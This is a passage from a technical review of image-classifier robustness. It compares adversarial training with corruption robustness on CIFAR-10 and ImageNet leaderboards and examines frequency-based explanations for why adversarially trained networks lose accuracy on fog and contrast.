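Generalist is better than its baseline in every column. The paper says the corruption scores are for the highest severity, but they look more like averages over all five severities, since the baselines keep 86% to 89% of their clean accuracy under corruption.

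The evidence that Generalist escapes the frontier has two weaknesses. First, its baselines are not strong. In the twenty-architecture comparison, ordinary adversarial training gave a WideResNet 81.5% on CIFAR-10-C, more than Generalist's 79.3%. The two studies used different training recipes, so this comparison is loose, but it suggests that some of Generalist's improvement only makes up for a weak starting point. Second, the corruption test includes no standard-trained network, so it doesn't measure the corruption gap between Generalist and standard training.

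The gains were smaller on ImageNet. Generalist raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 64.0% to 65.5% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 35.0% to 35.9%. Wang, Mo and colleagues did not test on ImageNet-C.

Other training methods can also do better than interpolating finished weights. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) used interpolation as a baseline for making CLIP robust. Its own method, which uses the original model as a guide during adversarial fine-tuning, had higher average clean and robust accuracy over 16 datasets. The tradeoff that a model soup can reach therefore depends on the models it combines, and better training can improve it.

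*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains one model on a range of perturbation budgets, including zero, and varies how often it trains on clean images. Doubling the weight on clean images raised a WRN-28-10's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 94.6% and lowered its accuracy at 8/255 from 48.3% to 46.6%. With a ResNet-18, the same change raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and accuracy at 8/255 by 1.4 points. Small networks can evidently fall short of the best tradeoff they could reach, which makes modest gains in both accuracies easier to find.

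None of the soups above includes a network trained on corrupted images. *Robust Weight Signatures* (2023) compares a network trained on clean images with the same architecture trained on corrupted ones and finds that the weights differ mostly in the early layers. Adding that difference to a network trained on clean images transfers some of the corruption robustness, even between datasets. Croce and colleagues expect that mixing more varied networks would help soups adapt to new kinds of images. Adding the weight difference from corruption training to an adversarially trained network, and measuring its AutoAttack and ImageNet-C accuracy, would directly test whether weight mixing can raise corruption accuracy at a fixed level of adversarial robustness.

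## What the robustness leaderboards show

RobustBench, the main leaderboard in this field, ranks ImageNet networks in one table for adversarial attacks and another for common corruptions. Only two networks appear in both. One is a standard ResNet-50 with no adversarial robustness, and the other is an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 that ranks near the bottom of both tables. The absence of a network that ranks high in both is only weak evidence of a tradeoff, because the best networks in each table mostly have no score in the other.

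### How the tables work

Croce and colleagues keep separate RobustBench tables for ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and common corruptions, with attack budgets of 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet. To be listed, a network must give an attacker usable gradients, return the same answer every time it sees the same image, and not run an optimisation while classifying. Defences that break these rules often stop standard attacks without being much harder to fool. For example, a network that first rounds its input to a few levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow even when a harmful perturbation exists.

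The team reruns AutoAttack on each submitted network, and the software flags results that look unreliable. One warning sign is that Square Attack, which uses only the output scores, succeeds where the gradient-based attacks failed. For one published defence, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 18.5%, but running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one cut this to 7.4%. The leaderboard therefore also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

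The corruption table reports corruption accuracy with no attacker involved, although its column is headed "robust accuracy", as in the attack tables. Each run of the submission script measures either a network's accuracy under AutoAttack or its corruption accuracy, so a team can enter one table without testing for the other.

### The ImageNet leaders

The next table shows the leading networks and the two that appear in both ImageNet tables, with scores in per cent from the project's code repository. The two approximate corruption scores were converted from the mCE values in ARES-Bench.

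| Network | Place, ℓ∞ table | Place, corruption table | Clean | AutoAttack at 4/255 | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, MIMIR | 1 | – | 78.6 | 59.7 | – |
| Swin-L, ARES-Bench team | 2 | – | 78.9 | 59.6 | about 54 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ARES-Bench team | 5 | – | 78.0 | 58.5 | about 52 |
| WideResNet-50-2, adversarial training | 24 | 11 | 68.6 | 38.1 | 36.1 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 30 | 10 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 39.5 |
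| ResNet-50, NoisyMix | – | 3 | 76.9 | – | 53.3 |
| DeiT-S | – | 2 | 79.8 | – | 62.9 |
| DeiT-B | – | 1 | 81.4 | – | 67.6 |

MIMIR combines adversarial robustness with masked image modelling, the kind of pretraining that SimMIM and MAE use. It leads the ARES-Bench Swin-L by 0.12 points, or six of the 5,000 test images, so the two are effectively tied. The corruption leaders, DeiT-B and DeiT-S, are plain vision transformers in base and small sizes. DeiT is a training recipe designed to work with ImageNet-1K alone.

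*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks on RobustBench, 29 of them labeled as using no extra training data. That label may not rule out pretraining, since Liu and colleagues wrote that ImageNet-21K weights let them train their larger robust models.

The top entry in the ℓ∞ table also depends on the attack. MeanSparse is an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. Bunzel lists a Swin-L with MeanSparse as the most robust ImageNet entry, with 62.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. The code repository gives the same network 58.9%, below the 59.6% of the Swin-L without the add-on. A stronger attack probably explains the difference, as it does on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse at 75.3% under AutoAttack, but at 73.1% under an attack that replaces the add-on's unhelpful gradients with an approximation.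 The same network without MeanSparse has 73.7%. The add-on seems to have made these networks harder to attack by the standard method, but not more robust.

### Filling in the missing scores

The adversarially trained Swin-L in ARES-Bench would rank second against attacks and third in the corruption table, with a corruption score of about 54%. It still shows the tradeoff, because the pretrained Swin-L in ARES-Bench, which had no adversarial training, scores about 69% by the same conversion and would lead the corruption table.

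The robust network would rank so high because the corruption table has only 12 entries, the newest from 2022, and eight of them are ResNet-50s. Stronger networks appear in *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, a ranking that collects published results. Its top entry is a DINOv2 ViT-g with an mCE of 28.2, or about 77% accuracy, followed by a CAFormer-B36 pretrained on ImageNet-21K (30.8) and the ViT-H fine-tuned with discrete adversarial training (31.4). The best corruption scores therefore belong to large networks with strong pretraining, and the robust Swin-L is more than 20 points behind the DINOv2 network.

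The WideResNet-50-2 is the only adversarially trained network with measured scores in both ImageNet tables. It scores 3.4 points lower on corruptions than the standard ResNet-50, but the two keep nearly the same share of their clean accuracy (53% and 51%). The 3.4-point difference isn't a corruption gap as defined here, because the architectures differ. The standard Wide-ResNet-50 in ARES-Bench scores about 52% on corruptions, which suggests a gap of about 16 points, though its newer training recipe probably accounts for part of the gap.

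There is less information about the adversarial robustness of the corruption leaders, since RobustBench gives no AutoAttack score for DeiT-B, DeiT-S or NoisyMix. Their robust accuracy at 4/255 is probably close to zero, as it is for nearly all networks without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, OODRobustBench attacked two of the corruption leaders and found almost no adversarial robustness.

### More overlap on CIFAR-10

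The CIFAR-10 tables share more networks, and adversarial training looks much better there. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 corruption table, the standard WRN-28-10 ranks last of 23 with 73.5% accuracy, below every adversarially trained network.

A WRN-70-16 from *Fixing Data Augmentation*, trained against ℓ2 attacks with extra photographs, comes closest to doing well on both kinds of leaderboard. It ranks fourth of 20 robust networks against ℓ2 attacks, with 82.3% accuracy, and twelfth on corruptions, with 88.2%. The top networks on corruptions reach 92.8%.

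Four of the entries are WRN-70-16 networks from an earlier study, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). They allow a cleaner comparison than most leaderboard entries because they differ in the type of attack used in training and in whether the training data included extra images. The table gives results in per cent, with the standard WRN-28-10 for reference. Robust accuracy is measured against the type of attack each network trained on.

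| Training | Extra images | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | Share of clean accuracy kept | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks, 8/255 | no | 85.3 | 76.4 | 90 | 57.1 |
| ℓ∞ attacks, 8/255 | yes | 91.1 | 81.8 | 90 | 65.9 |
| ℓ2 attacks, 0.5 | no | 90.9 | 84.9 | 93 | 74.5 |
| ℓ2 attacks, 0.5 | yes | 94.7 | 87.7 | 93 | 80.5 |
| Standard WRN-28-10 | no | 94.8 | 73.5 | 78 | 0.0 |

Extra images raised the ℓ∞-trained network's clean accuracy by 5.8 points and its corruption accuracy by 5.5. The share of clean accuracy that it kept under corruption did not change. This is direct evidence that more data improves corruption accuracy in a robust network of fixed size by improving its accuracy in general. It also supports the earlier estimate for networks trained on generated images, which assumed that they keep about 90% of their clean accuracy under corruption. No network trained on generated images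 has a score in the CIFAR-10 corruption table.

Training against ℓ2 attacks gave better corruption accuracy than training against ℓ∞ attacks, both with and without extra images. This may be partly because the ℓ2 budget is smaller, as Kireev and colleagues found that weaker attacks in training gave better corruption accuracy. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the ℓ∞ budget, gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ2 networks' high robust accuracy is therefore not comparable with that of the ℓ∞ networks.

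The standard WRN-28-10 is also a weak baseline. The standard WideResNet in the twenty-architecture comparison reached 83.9% on CIFAR-10-C, higher than all five ℓ∞-trained networks in the RobustBench table. The best of those five reached 82.8%, even though it is much larger than a WRN-28-10 and was trained on extra photographs.

### The 2021 analysis and later evidence

When the RobustBench paper appeared in 2021, the leaderboard had more than 120 evaluations. Croce and colleagues used the collected networks to study how adversarial robustness relates to other properties, including performance on shifted data, calibration and privacy. They found that robust networks are underconfident, meaning they assign too low a probability to their own answers.

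The study found a linear relation between robust accuracy on original and shifted images, which OODRobustBench later extended to ImageNet. The project's documentation also reports that adversarial training improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C on average. That benefit did not carry over to ImageNet, where adversarial training lowered corruption accuracy in nearly all of ARES-Bench's matched pairs. Readers of the 2021 analysis could easily confuse the two results.

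In May 2022, the team found that its ImageNet evaluation had been resizing and cropping ImageNet-C images that were already the right size. Fixing this swapped the top two entries in the corruption table. The team also added ImageNet-3DCC, a set of 12 corruptions that uses the geometry of each scene, so that fog, for example, can thicken with distance. The ranking still depends on ImageNet-C alone.

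### One toolkit, two featured networks

*EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a software toolkit that covers both kinds of robustness and includes 27 training methods and network designs. It features a Swin-B for adversarial robustness, with 47.42% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 75.1% clean accuracy. For corruptions, it features a different network, the ViT-H with an mCE of 31.4.

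The toolkit's results are in two tables. One lists clean accuracy and AutoAttack scores, and the other lists clean accuracy and scores on seven altered test sets. No network has both an AutoAttack score and an ImageNet-C score. The team labels three of the 27 methods as useful for both kinds of robustness, but two of these are only in the table without AutoAttack, and the third is in neither table.

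ViT-B/16 appears in both tables, but with different training. With adversarial training, it has 70.6% clean accuracy and 43.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. With discrete adversarial training, it has 81.4% clean accuracy and an mCE of 45.6. The difference in clean accuracy shows how far apart the two training goals are, but measuring the tradeoff would also require the first model's mCE and the second model's AutoAttack accuracy, which the tables don't include.

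### Why an empty corner is weak evidence

Leaderboards compare finished networks, so differences in training recipe can hide the effects of architecture and scale or be mistaken for them. RobustBench's ImageNet table lists three adversarially trained Swin-Bs with robust accuracies of 38.3%, 55.9% and 56.2%. EasyRobust reports 47.4% for its Swin-B with the same attack, budget and test images. Since robust accuracy varies by 18 points within one architecture, small differences between architectures are weak evidence that one is more robust.

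Corruption scores also depend on the training recipe. Mao and colleagues reimplemented AdvProp, the co-training method with separate normalisation layers, and got an mCE of 77.6 for a ResNet-50. The method's official network has an mCE of 70.8, and a standard ResNet-50 has about 76.7, so the official version is clearly better than the standard network and the reimplementation is slightly worse.

The entries are also not all independent. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* selected networks from the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet entries and excluded seven because they were the ARES-Bench ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, smaller versions of them, or networks built on their weights. In the code repository's table, five of the top six networks are the ARES-Bench ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L or use their weights, so the top of the table mostly reflects one team's recipe.

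RobustBench is missing some of the strongest networks. Bunzel reports that the leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, and it does not include AdvXL's ViT-g, which has 71.0% robust accuracy and would lead the ImageNet table by 11 points.

RobustBench also lacks the matched standard networks needed to measure how much performance is lost through adversarial training. Bunzel added them to compare clean accuracy. On ImageNet, robust networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate than standard networks of the same or the closest available architecture, with differences ranging from 20.5 points worse to 0.4 points better. Many of the baselines use older training recipes, so the true loss is probably larger. Bunzel warns that the results may differ on corrupted images, but the study has no corruption scores.

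The main limitation is that almost every entrant trained for only one table. None of the ImageNet entries appears to combine adversarial training at 4/255 with an augmentation method from the corruption table, such as NoisyMix. It may be that no network leads both tables only because few teams have tried to build one. The matched pairs in ARES-Bench are better evidence of a tradeoff because they compare the two kinds of training directly, but they don't test this combination either.

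MixedNUTS, an existing entry, would be an easy test. It combines the outputs of a standard ConvNeXtV2-L and a robust Swin-L, and has 81.5% clean accuracy and 58.5% robust accuracy, compared with 78.9% and 59.6% for the robust Swin-L alone. The network is publicly available, but RobustBench does not list an ImageNet-C score for it. If the standard network determines the prediction on most corrupted images, MixedNUTS could gain much more on corruptions than the 2.6 points it gains on clean images. The gain would be small if the robust network usually determines the prediction when the standard network has low confidence.

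## Why fog and contrast suffer

An average over 15 corruptions can hide opposite effects on individual ones. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training makes a network much more accurate on noisy and pixelated images and 17 points less accurate on foggy ones. The usual explanation is that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail and depend on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and low contrast disturb. The largest networks in ARES-Bench also shift towards broad patterns after adversarial training. But the explanation fails some direct tests, and published scores for large robust ImageNet networks are mostly averages that do not separate fog from noise.

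### Images as sums of waves

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the picture, like a sky that darkens towards one side. High-frequency patterns alternate every few pixels, like fur or gravel. The Fourier transform computes how strong each pattern is.

Yin and colleagues applied it to the difference between a corrupted image $C(X)$ and the original $X$. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies, so noise mainly drowns out fine detail. Blur removes fine detail. The changes made by fog and reduced contrast are mostly at low frequencies. The team measured the high-frequency share of each corruption as

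$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

where $H$ is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. A value near 1 means that the corruption mostly alters fine detail.

### Accuracy by type of corruption

The next table gives their results, in per cent, for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five severities. "Noise" means training on images with added Gaussian noise. AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of image transformations. The team removed the brightness and contrast changes from it because the test includes them.

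| Test images | Standard | Adversarial | Change | Noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | −9.0 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | +23.4 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | +15.0 | 92.3 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 68.8 | +14.5 | 83.1 | 85.6 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | +12.1 | 89.8 | 70.7 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 81.8 | +11.4 | 91.7 | 81.3 |
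| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | +9.4 | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 85.4 | +5.3 | 90.8 | 81.4 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 82.8 | +2.3 | 81.6 | 89.9 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 80.5 | −0.3 | 77.2 | 84.9 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.6 | −1.0 | 83.7 | 92.3 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 82.6 | −2.5 | 88.4 | 89.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 86.0 | 81.8 | −4.2 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | −5.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 |
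| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | −7.9 | 92.4 | 96.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | −17.3 | 71.9 | 94.6 |
| Average of corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | +3.7 | 82.9 | 86.1 |

Adversarial training raised the average corruption accuracy by 3.7 points but worsened the team's mCE from 100 to 108. This mCE averages the ratios of the network's error rates to those of the standard network, instead of AlexNet. The error rate rose from 10.0% to 27.4% on fog, a factor of 2.7, and from 5.1% to 13.0% on brightness, a factor of 2.6. When the ratios are averaged, these increases outweigh much larger gains in points on noise and glass blur.

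Averaging over severities also makes the fog problem look milder than it is. The standard network's accuracy on fog falls from 96.1% at the lowest severity to 90.7% at the fourth, then drops to 74.3% at the highest. RobustBench's small fog test, in which robust networks did far worse than a standard one, used only the highest severity. ARES-Bench, however, found that robust networks' disadvantage, averaged over all corruptions, was smallest at the highest severity.

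*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) had already reported that both adversarial training and noise augmentation greatly reduce accuracy on severe fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues cite a drop from 85.7% to 55.3% for adversarial training at the highest contrast severity. The 85.7% is hard to reconcile with the standard network's lower average of 82.3% over all severities, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

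### How much follows from lower clean accuracy

The adversarially trained network also lost 9 points of clean accuracy. The next table shows the share of clean accuracy each network keeps on three of the corruptions.

| Share of clean accuracy kept | Standard | Adversarial | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 93% | 83% | 77% |
| Contrast | 85% | 88% | 61% |
| Brightness | 99% | 100% | 99% |

If the adversarially trained network had kept the same share of its clean accuracy on fog as the standard one, it would have scored about 81.5%. By this method, about half of its 17-point loss on fog comes from lower clean accuracy and half from extra fragility. Lower clean accuracy is enough to explain its losses on contrast and brightness, averaged over severities.

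Lower clean accuracy does not fully explain the losses on fog and contrast. The best evidence is noise augmentation, which lowered clean accuracy by only 2.6 points but accuracy on fog by 18 and on contrast by 25. Training against small, irregular changes to pixels can therefore hurt accuracy on these corruptions with little loss of clean accuracy.

Liu, Tang and colleagues found no extra fragility after adversarial training in any of their twenty CIFAR-10 architectures, but they averaged over all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network also keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy on average than the standard network (93% against 80%). In these averages, the gains on noise and blur hide the loss on fog.

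### Evidence for the frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues tested the frequency explanation by adding one wave pattern at a time to an image:

$$\tilde X_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a wave pattern with norm 1 at the frequency $(i,j)$, $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is randomly 1 or −1. Plotting the error rate at each frequency shows where the network is most sensitive. On CIFAR-10, the standard network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained and noise-trained networks were much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest. When the team added noise in a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

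They also placed a fixed filter in front of a network that had no adversarial training. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies, and a high-pass filter removes low ones. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to standard training, in percentage points.

| Network and change | Clean | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, low-pass filter | −3.9 | +6.7 | −8.1 | −13.1 |
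| WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, high-pass filter | −2.5 | −14.0 | −1.9 | −4.2 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, low-pass filter | −5.4 | +6.0 | −16.8 | −9.8 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, high-pass filter | −1.2 | −4.6 | +7.4 | +4.6 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, noise augmentation | −2.0 | +25.3 | −9.8 | −8.7 |

Removing fine detail was enough to lower accuracy on fog and contrast and raise it on noise, even without adversarial training. The ImageNet high-pass filter, which removed only a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, raised accuracy on fog by 7.4 points. This suggests that even an ordinary ResNet-50 relies on very low frequencies in a way that makes it vulnerable to fog.

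*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found a stronger version of this effect in ResNet-50s trained on tasks where texture matters most. Even at the lowest severity, fog reduced accuracy by as much as 70%, and removing low-frequency components improved it by up to 40%. These networks had learned shortcuts, low-frequency patterns that happen to correlate with the right answer in the training images, and fog heavily alters these patterns.

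Adversarial training also changes which attacks succeed. The perturbations that fool a standard network are spread evenly over frequencies, while those that fool an adversarially trained one are mostly low-frequency, as is most of the content of photographs. Similarly, *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) describes earlier work which found that standard networks are sensitive to all but low frequencies, and adversarially trained ones to low-frequency noise.

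### Where the frequency explanation fails

Yin and colleagues tested whether training on low-frequency noise helps with fog, as it should if sensitivity to low frequencies causes the problem. They generated random noise with the same strength as fog at every frequency and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns but did worse than a standard network on fog itself at every severity. At the highest severity, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the standard network.

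The team argues that photographs carry so much of their information at low frequencies that a network cannot easily learn to ignore those frequencies, whereas it can do without fine detail. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that random low-frequency changes destroy the natural statistics of the images. So although a network can become robust to noise by learning to ignore the affected frequencies, there is no simple equivalent for fog.

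In Herrmann and colleagues' experiments, the pyramid attack helped but random noise with the same pyramid structure did not help either. Structured changes seem to help only when an attacker chooses them or when they are realistic image transformations, such as those in AutoAugment. Without its contrast and brightness operations, AutoAugment raised accuracy to 94.6% on fog and 95.3% on contrast, and it lowered accuracy only on pixelation. So there is no general conflict between handling noise and handling fog.

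Brightness is also hard to explain by frequency alone. *FastDINOv2* (2025), following Yin and colleagues' approach, groups it with fog, frost and contrast as a low-frequency corruption. Yet the adversarially trained WRN-28-10 is almost as accurate on brightened images (87.1%) as on clean ones (87.3%).

The size of the differences between pixels may matter more than their frequency. Brightening an image raises all its values together and mostly keeps these differences. Reducing contrast shrinks them. If $m$ is the image's mean brightness and $c$ the fraction of contrast that remains, the change is

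$$C(X)-X = -(1-c)(X-m)$$

This removes the same fraction of every wave pattern except the constant background. The change looks low-frequency only because photographs are mostly low-frequency.

Suppose that light and dark stripes in a picture differ by 40 steps out of 255. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 steps can reduce the difference to 24, so the stripes remain a reliable clue. At 30% contrast, the stripes differ by only 12 steps, and the attacker can reverse them. A network trained to ignore changes this small may also ignore the faint stripes even without an attack. Fog would cause similar trouble because its bright haze also reduces contrast.

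This alternative fits the large contrast loss after noise augmentation, since that training used noise with a standard deviation of up to 25 steps. It also fits the brightness result, but it doesn't explain why the adversarially trained network kept a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy on low-contrast images than the standard network did. Neither Yin and colleagues nor the later studies tested this alternative separately from the frequency account.

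### Frequency use in large robust networks

Liu and colleagues measured frequency use in the ImageNet networks of ARES-Bench. For every image that a network classified correctly, they removed the high frequencies and found the narrowest low-pass filter that still allowed the right answer. The average width of this filter is the network's frequency bias:

$$f_{\text{bias}}=\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N'}\min f_c(x_i)$$

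where $N'$ is the number of correctly classified images and $f_c(x_i)$ is a filter width that keeps image $x_i$ correct. A lower value means that the network needs less fine detail. The table sets the results for seven networks beside their corruption gaps in points of mCE.

| Network | Frequency bias, standard | Frequency bias, adversarial | Fall | Corruption gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.1 | 22.8 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
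| ConvNeXt-S | 29.9 | 23.9 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.7 | 21.9 | 4.8 | 14.7 |
| ViT-B | 28.5 | 21.3 | 7.2 | −2.3 |
| XCiT-L | 28.6 | 25.7 | 2.9 | 18.2 |
| Swin-S | 30.5 | 21.6 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| Swin-L | 24.9 | 20.8 | 4.1 | – |

Adversarial training lowered the frequency bias in all fourteen networks that Liu and colleagues measured, including those with nearly 200 million parameters. The drop was smaller in the larger ConvNeXts, XCiTs and Swins. In the ConvNeXts and Swins, this is mainly because the larger standard versions already needed less fine detail. The standard XCiTs needed about the same amount at every size, but the larger robust ones needed more than the smaller ones. The "standard" Swin-L is probably the pretrained version, since the benchmark includes no other Swin-L without adversarial training.

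These values somewhat overstate the shift if easy images need less detail, because a robust network classifies fewer images correctly and those are probably the easier ones. The measure also does not show that relying on low frequencies harms corruption robustness. Standard networks need less fine detail as they grow from ConvNeXt-S to ConvNeXt-L, yet their corruption scores improve.

Across the thirteen matched pairs with both measurements, the correlation between the fall in frequency bias and the corruption gap is about −0.65, so pairs with a larger shift towards low frequencies tend to have a smaller gap. Without the three XCiTs, which trained with little augmentation, the correlation is about −0.36. This does not refute the frequency explanation, because that explanation predicts gains on noise as well as losses on fog. But the size of the shift is not useful for predicting the overall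 corruption gap.

### Fog, contrast and attacks together

Fog and contrast also cause the largest drops in robust accuracy. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks lost an average of 30 points of robust accuracy under fog and 32 under contrast, compared with 18 across all the altered test sets.

This agrees with the frequency explanation but also has a simpler cause. Reducing an image's contrast leaves the attacker's budget unchanged, so at 30% contrast a perturbation of 8/255 is as large relative to the picture as one of about 27/255 at full contrast. The networks were trained against perturbations of 8/255, so they would probably lose much of their robustness even if they handled low frequencies perfectly.

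Networks that are more robust on original images are hardly more robust on foggy ones. On ImageNet, the line relating robust accuracy on the two has a slope of about 0.1, so ten points gained on original images bring about one on foggy ones. Going from the robust ResNet-50, at 32.0% on original images, to the Swin-L, at 59.8%, would add only about three points on foggy images. The line reaches about 8% on foggy images at perfect robustness on original ones, which would put the Swin-L near 4%. AdvXL's ViT-g, with 71.0% robust accuracy on original images, would gain about one more point.

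These estimates are rough because fog and contrast fit a straight line less well than most corruptions do. On CIFAR-10, the fit gets worse as Li and colleagues remove the weaker networks, which suggests that strong networks deviate most from the line. Some large networks may therefore do better on foggy images than the line predicts, and others may do worse.

### Transformers that gain on fog

The clearest results by corruption type for a transformer come from *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, which alters a coded version of the image. The table gives the percentage accuracy of its ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C.

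| Corruption | Standard | Discrete adversarial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 58.4 | 70.3 | +11.9 |
| Snow | 52.1 | 64.0 | +11.9 |
| Contrast | 60.2 | 71.7 | +11.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 61.9 | 71.3 | +9.4 |
| Frost | 59.5 | 68.2 | +8.7 |
| Fog | 61.6 | 69.6 | +8.0 |
| Brightness | 74.8 | 78.2 | +3.4 |
| Pixelation | 65.9 | 67.7 | +1.8 |
| Average of all 15 | 57.2 | 65.2 | +8.0 |

The ViT's accuracy improved on fog by as much as the average and on contrast by more, so it shows no low-frequency penalty. The same method lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on both, to 41.5% on fog and 36.5% on contrast. But this training does not provide robustness at 4/255, and it removes much of the pixel noise that pushes networks away from fine detail. The result therefore does not show that ordinary adversarial training would also improve a transformer's accuracy on fog and contrast.

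Training on adversarial images can make a transformer use more fine detail. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) tested adversarial perturbations as data augmentation for a ViT-B that reached 82.0% clean accuracy without them. High-frequency perturbations with a budget of 2/255 added 1.0 point and strengthened the network's ability to capture high frequencies, while low-frequency perturbations brought no gain. Yin and colleagues found the opposite shift after full adversarial training. The smaller budget and the different use of attacked images may both contribute to this difference. The gain in clean accuracy does not show how the training affects accuracy on fog.

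*FastDINOv2* reports a frequency tradeoff in transformers without any attack. It starts training on low-frequency versions of the images. The networks handled low-frequency corruptions better than the baseline but were more sensitive to high-frequency ones. Accuracy across the four variants ranged from 38% to 48% on fog and from 46% to 55% on contrast, so choices in ordinary pretraining can also change these scores by about ten points.

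*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* tests transfer between corruptions, although it did not use worst-case perturbations. It fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 separately on three strengths of Gaussian blur and three of Gaussian noise, using 10,000 images each time. Training on blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to between 72.5% and 75.3%, but accuracy on noisy and clean images barely changed.

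The study calls blur a low-frequency corruption because it leaves low frequencies in place. In Yin and colleagues' terms, blur and noise both mainly affect high frequencies. A network that learned from blurred images to use less fine detail should also do better on noise, as the WRN-28-10 with a low-pass filter did. The lack of transfer to noise suggests that the fine-tuned ViT learned to handle blur itself instead of changing which frequencies it relies on. The network's internal features also looked much the same before and after training. But the test used only 1,000 images and included neither fog nor contrast.

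### Whether robust networks must rely on low frequencies

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) suggests that reliance on low frequencies is a side effect of the usual training rather than a requirement for adversarial robustness. It compared seven networks trained with neural guidance with two that had been pushed towards low frequencies. Those two shifted much further towards low frequencies but gained less robustness. Yin and colleagues also note that filtering out high frequencies does not protect a standard network, because an attacker can find errors at the remaining frequencies.

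A network might therefore keep its robustness while recovering some use of fine detail, which would help on fog if the frequency explanation is right. It is still unclear whether large robust networks need this change. Comparing the robust ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L from ARES-Bench with their standard or pretrained versions on each corruption would help answer this and require no new training. If the problem is reliance on low frequencies, the robust versions should keep a smaller share of their clean accuracy than the standard versions on fog, contrast and brightness. If the problem is lost contrast, they should keep a smaller share on fog and contrast but not on brightness. If the only cause is lower clean accuracy, both versions should keep about the same share on all three.
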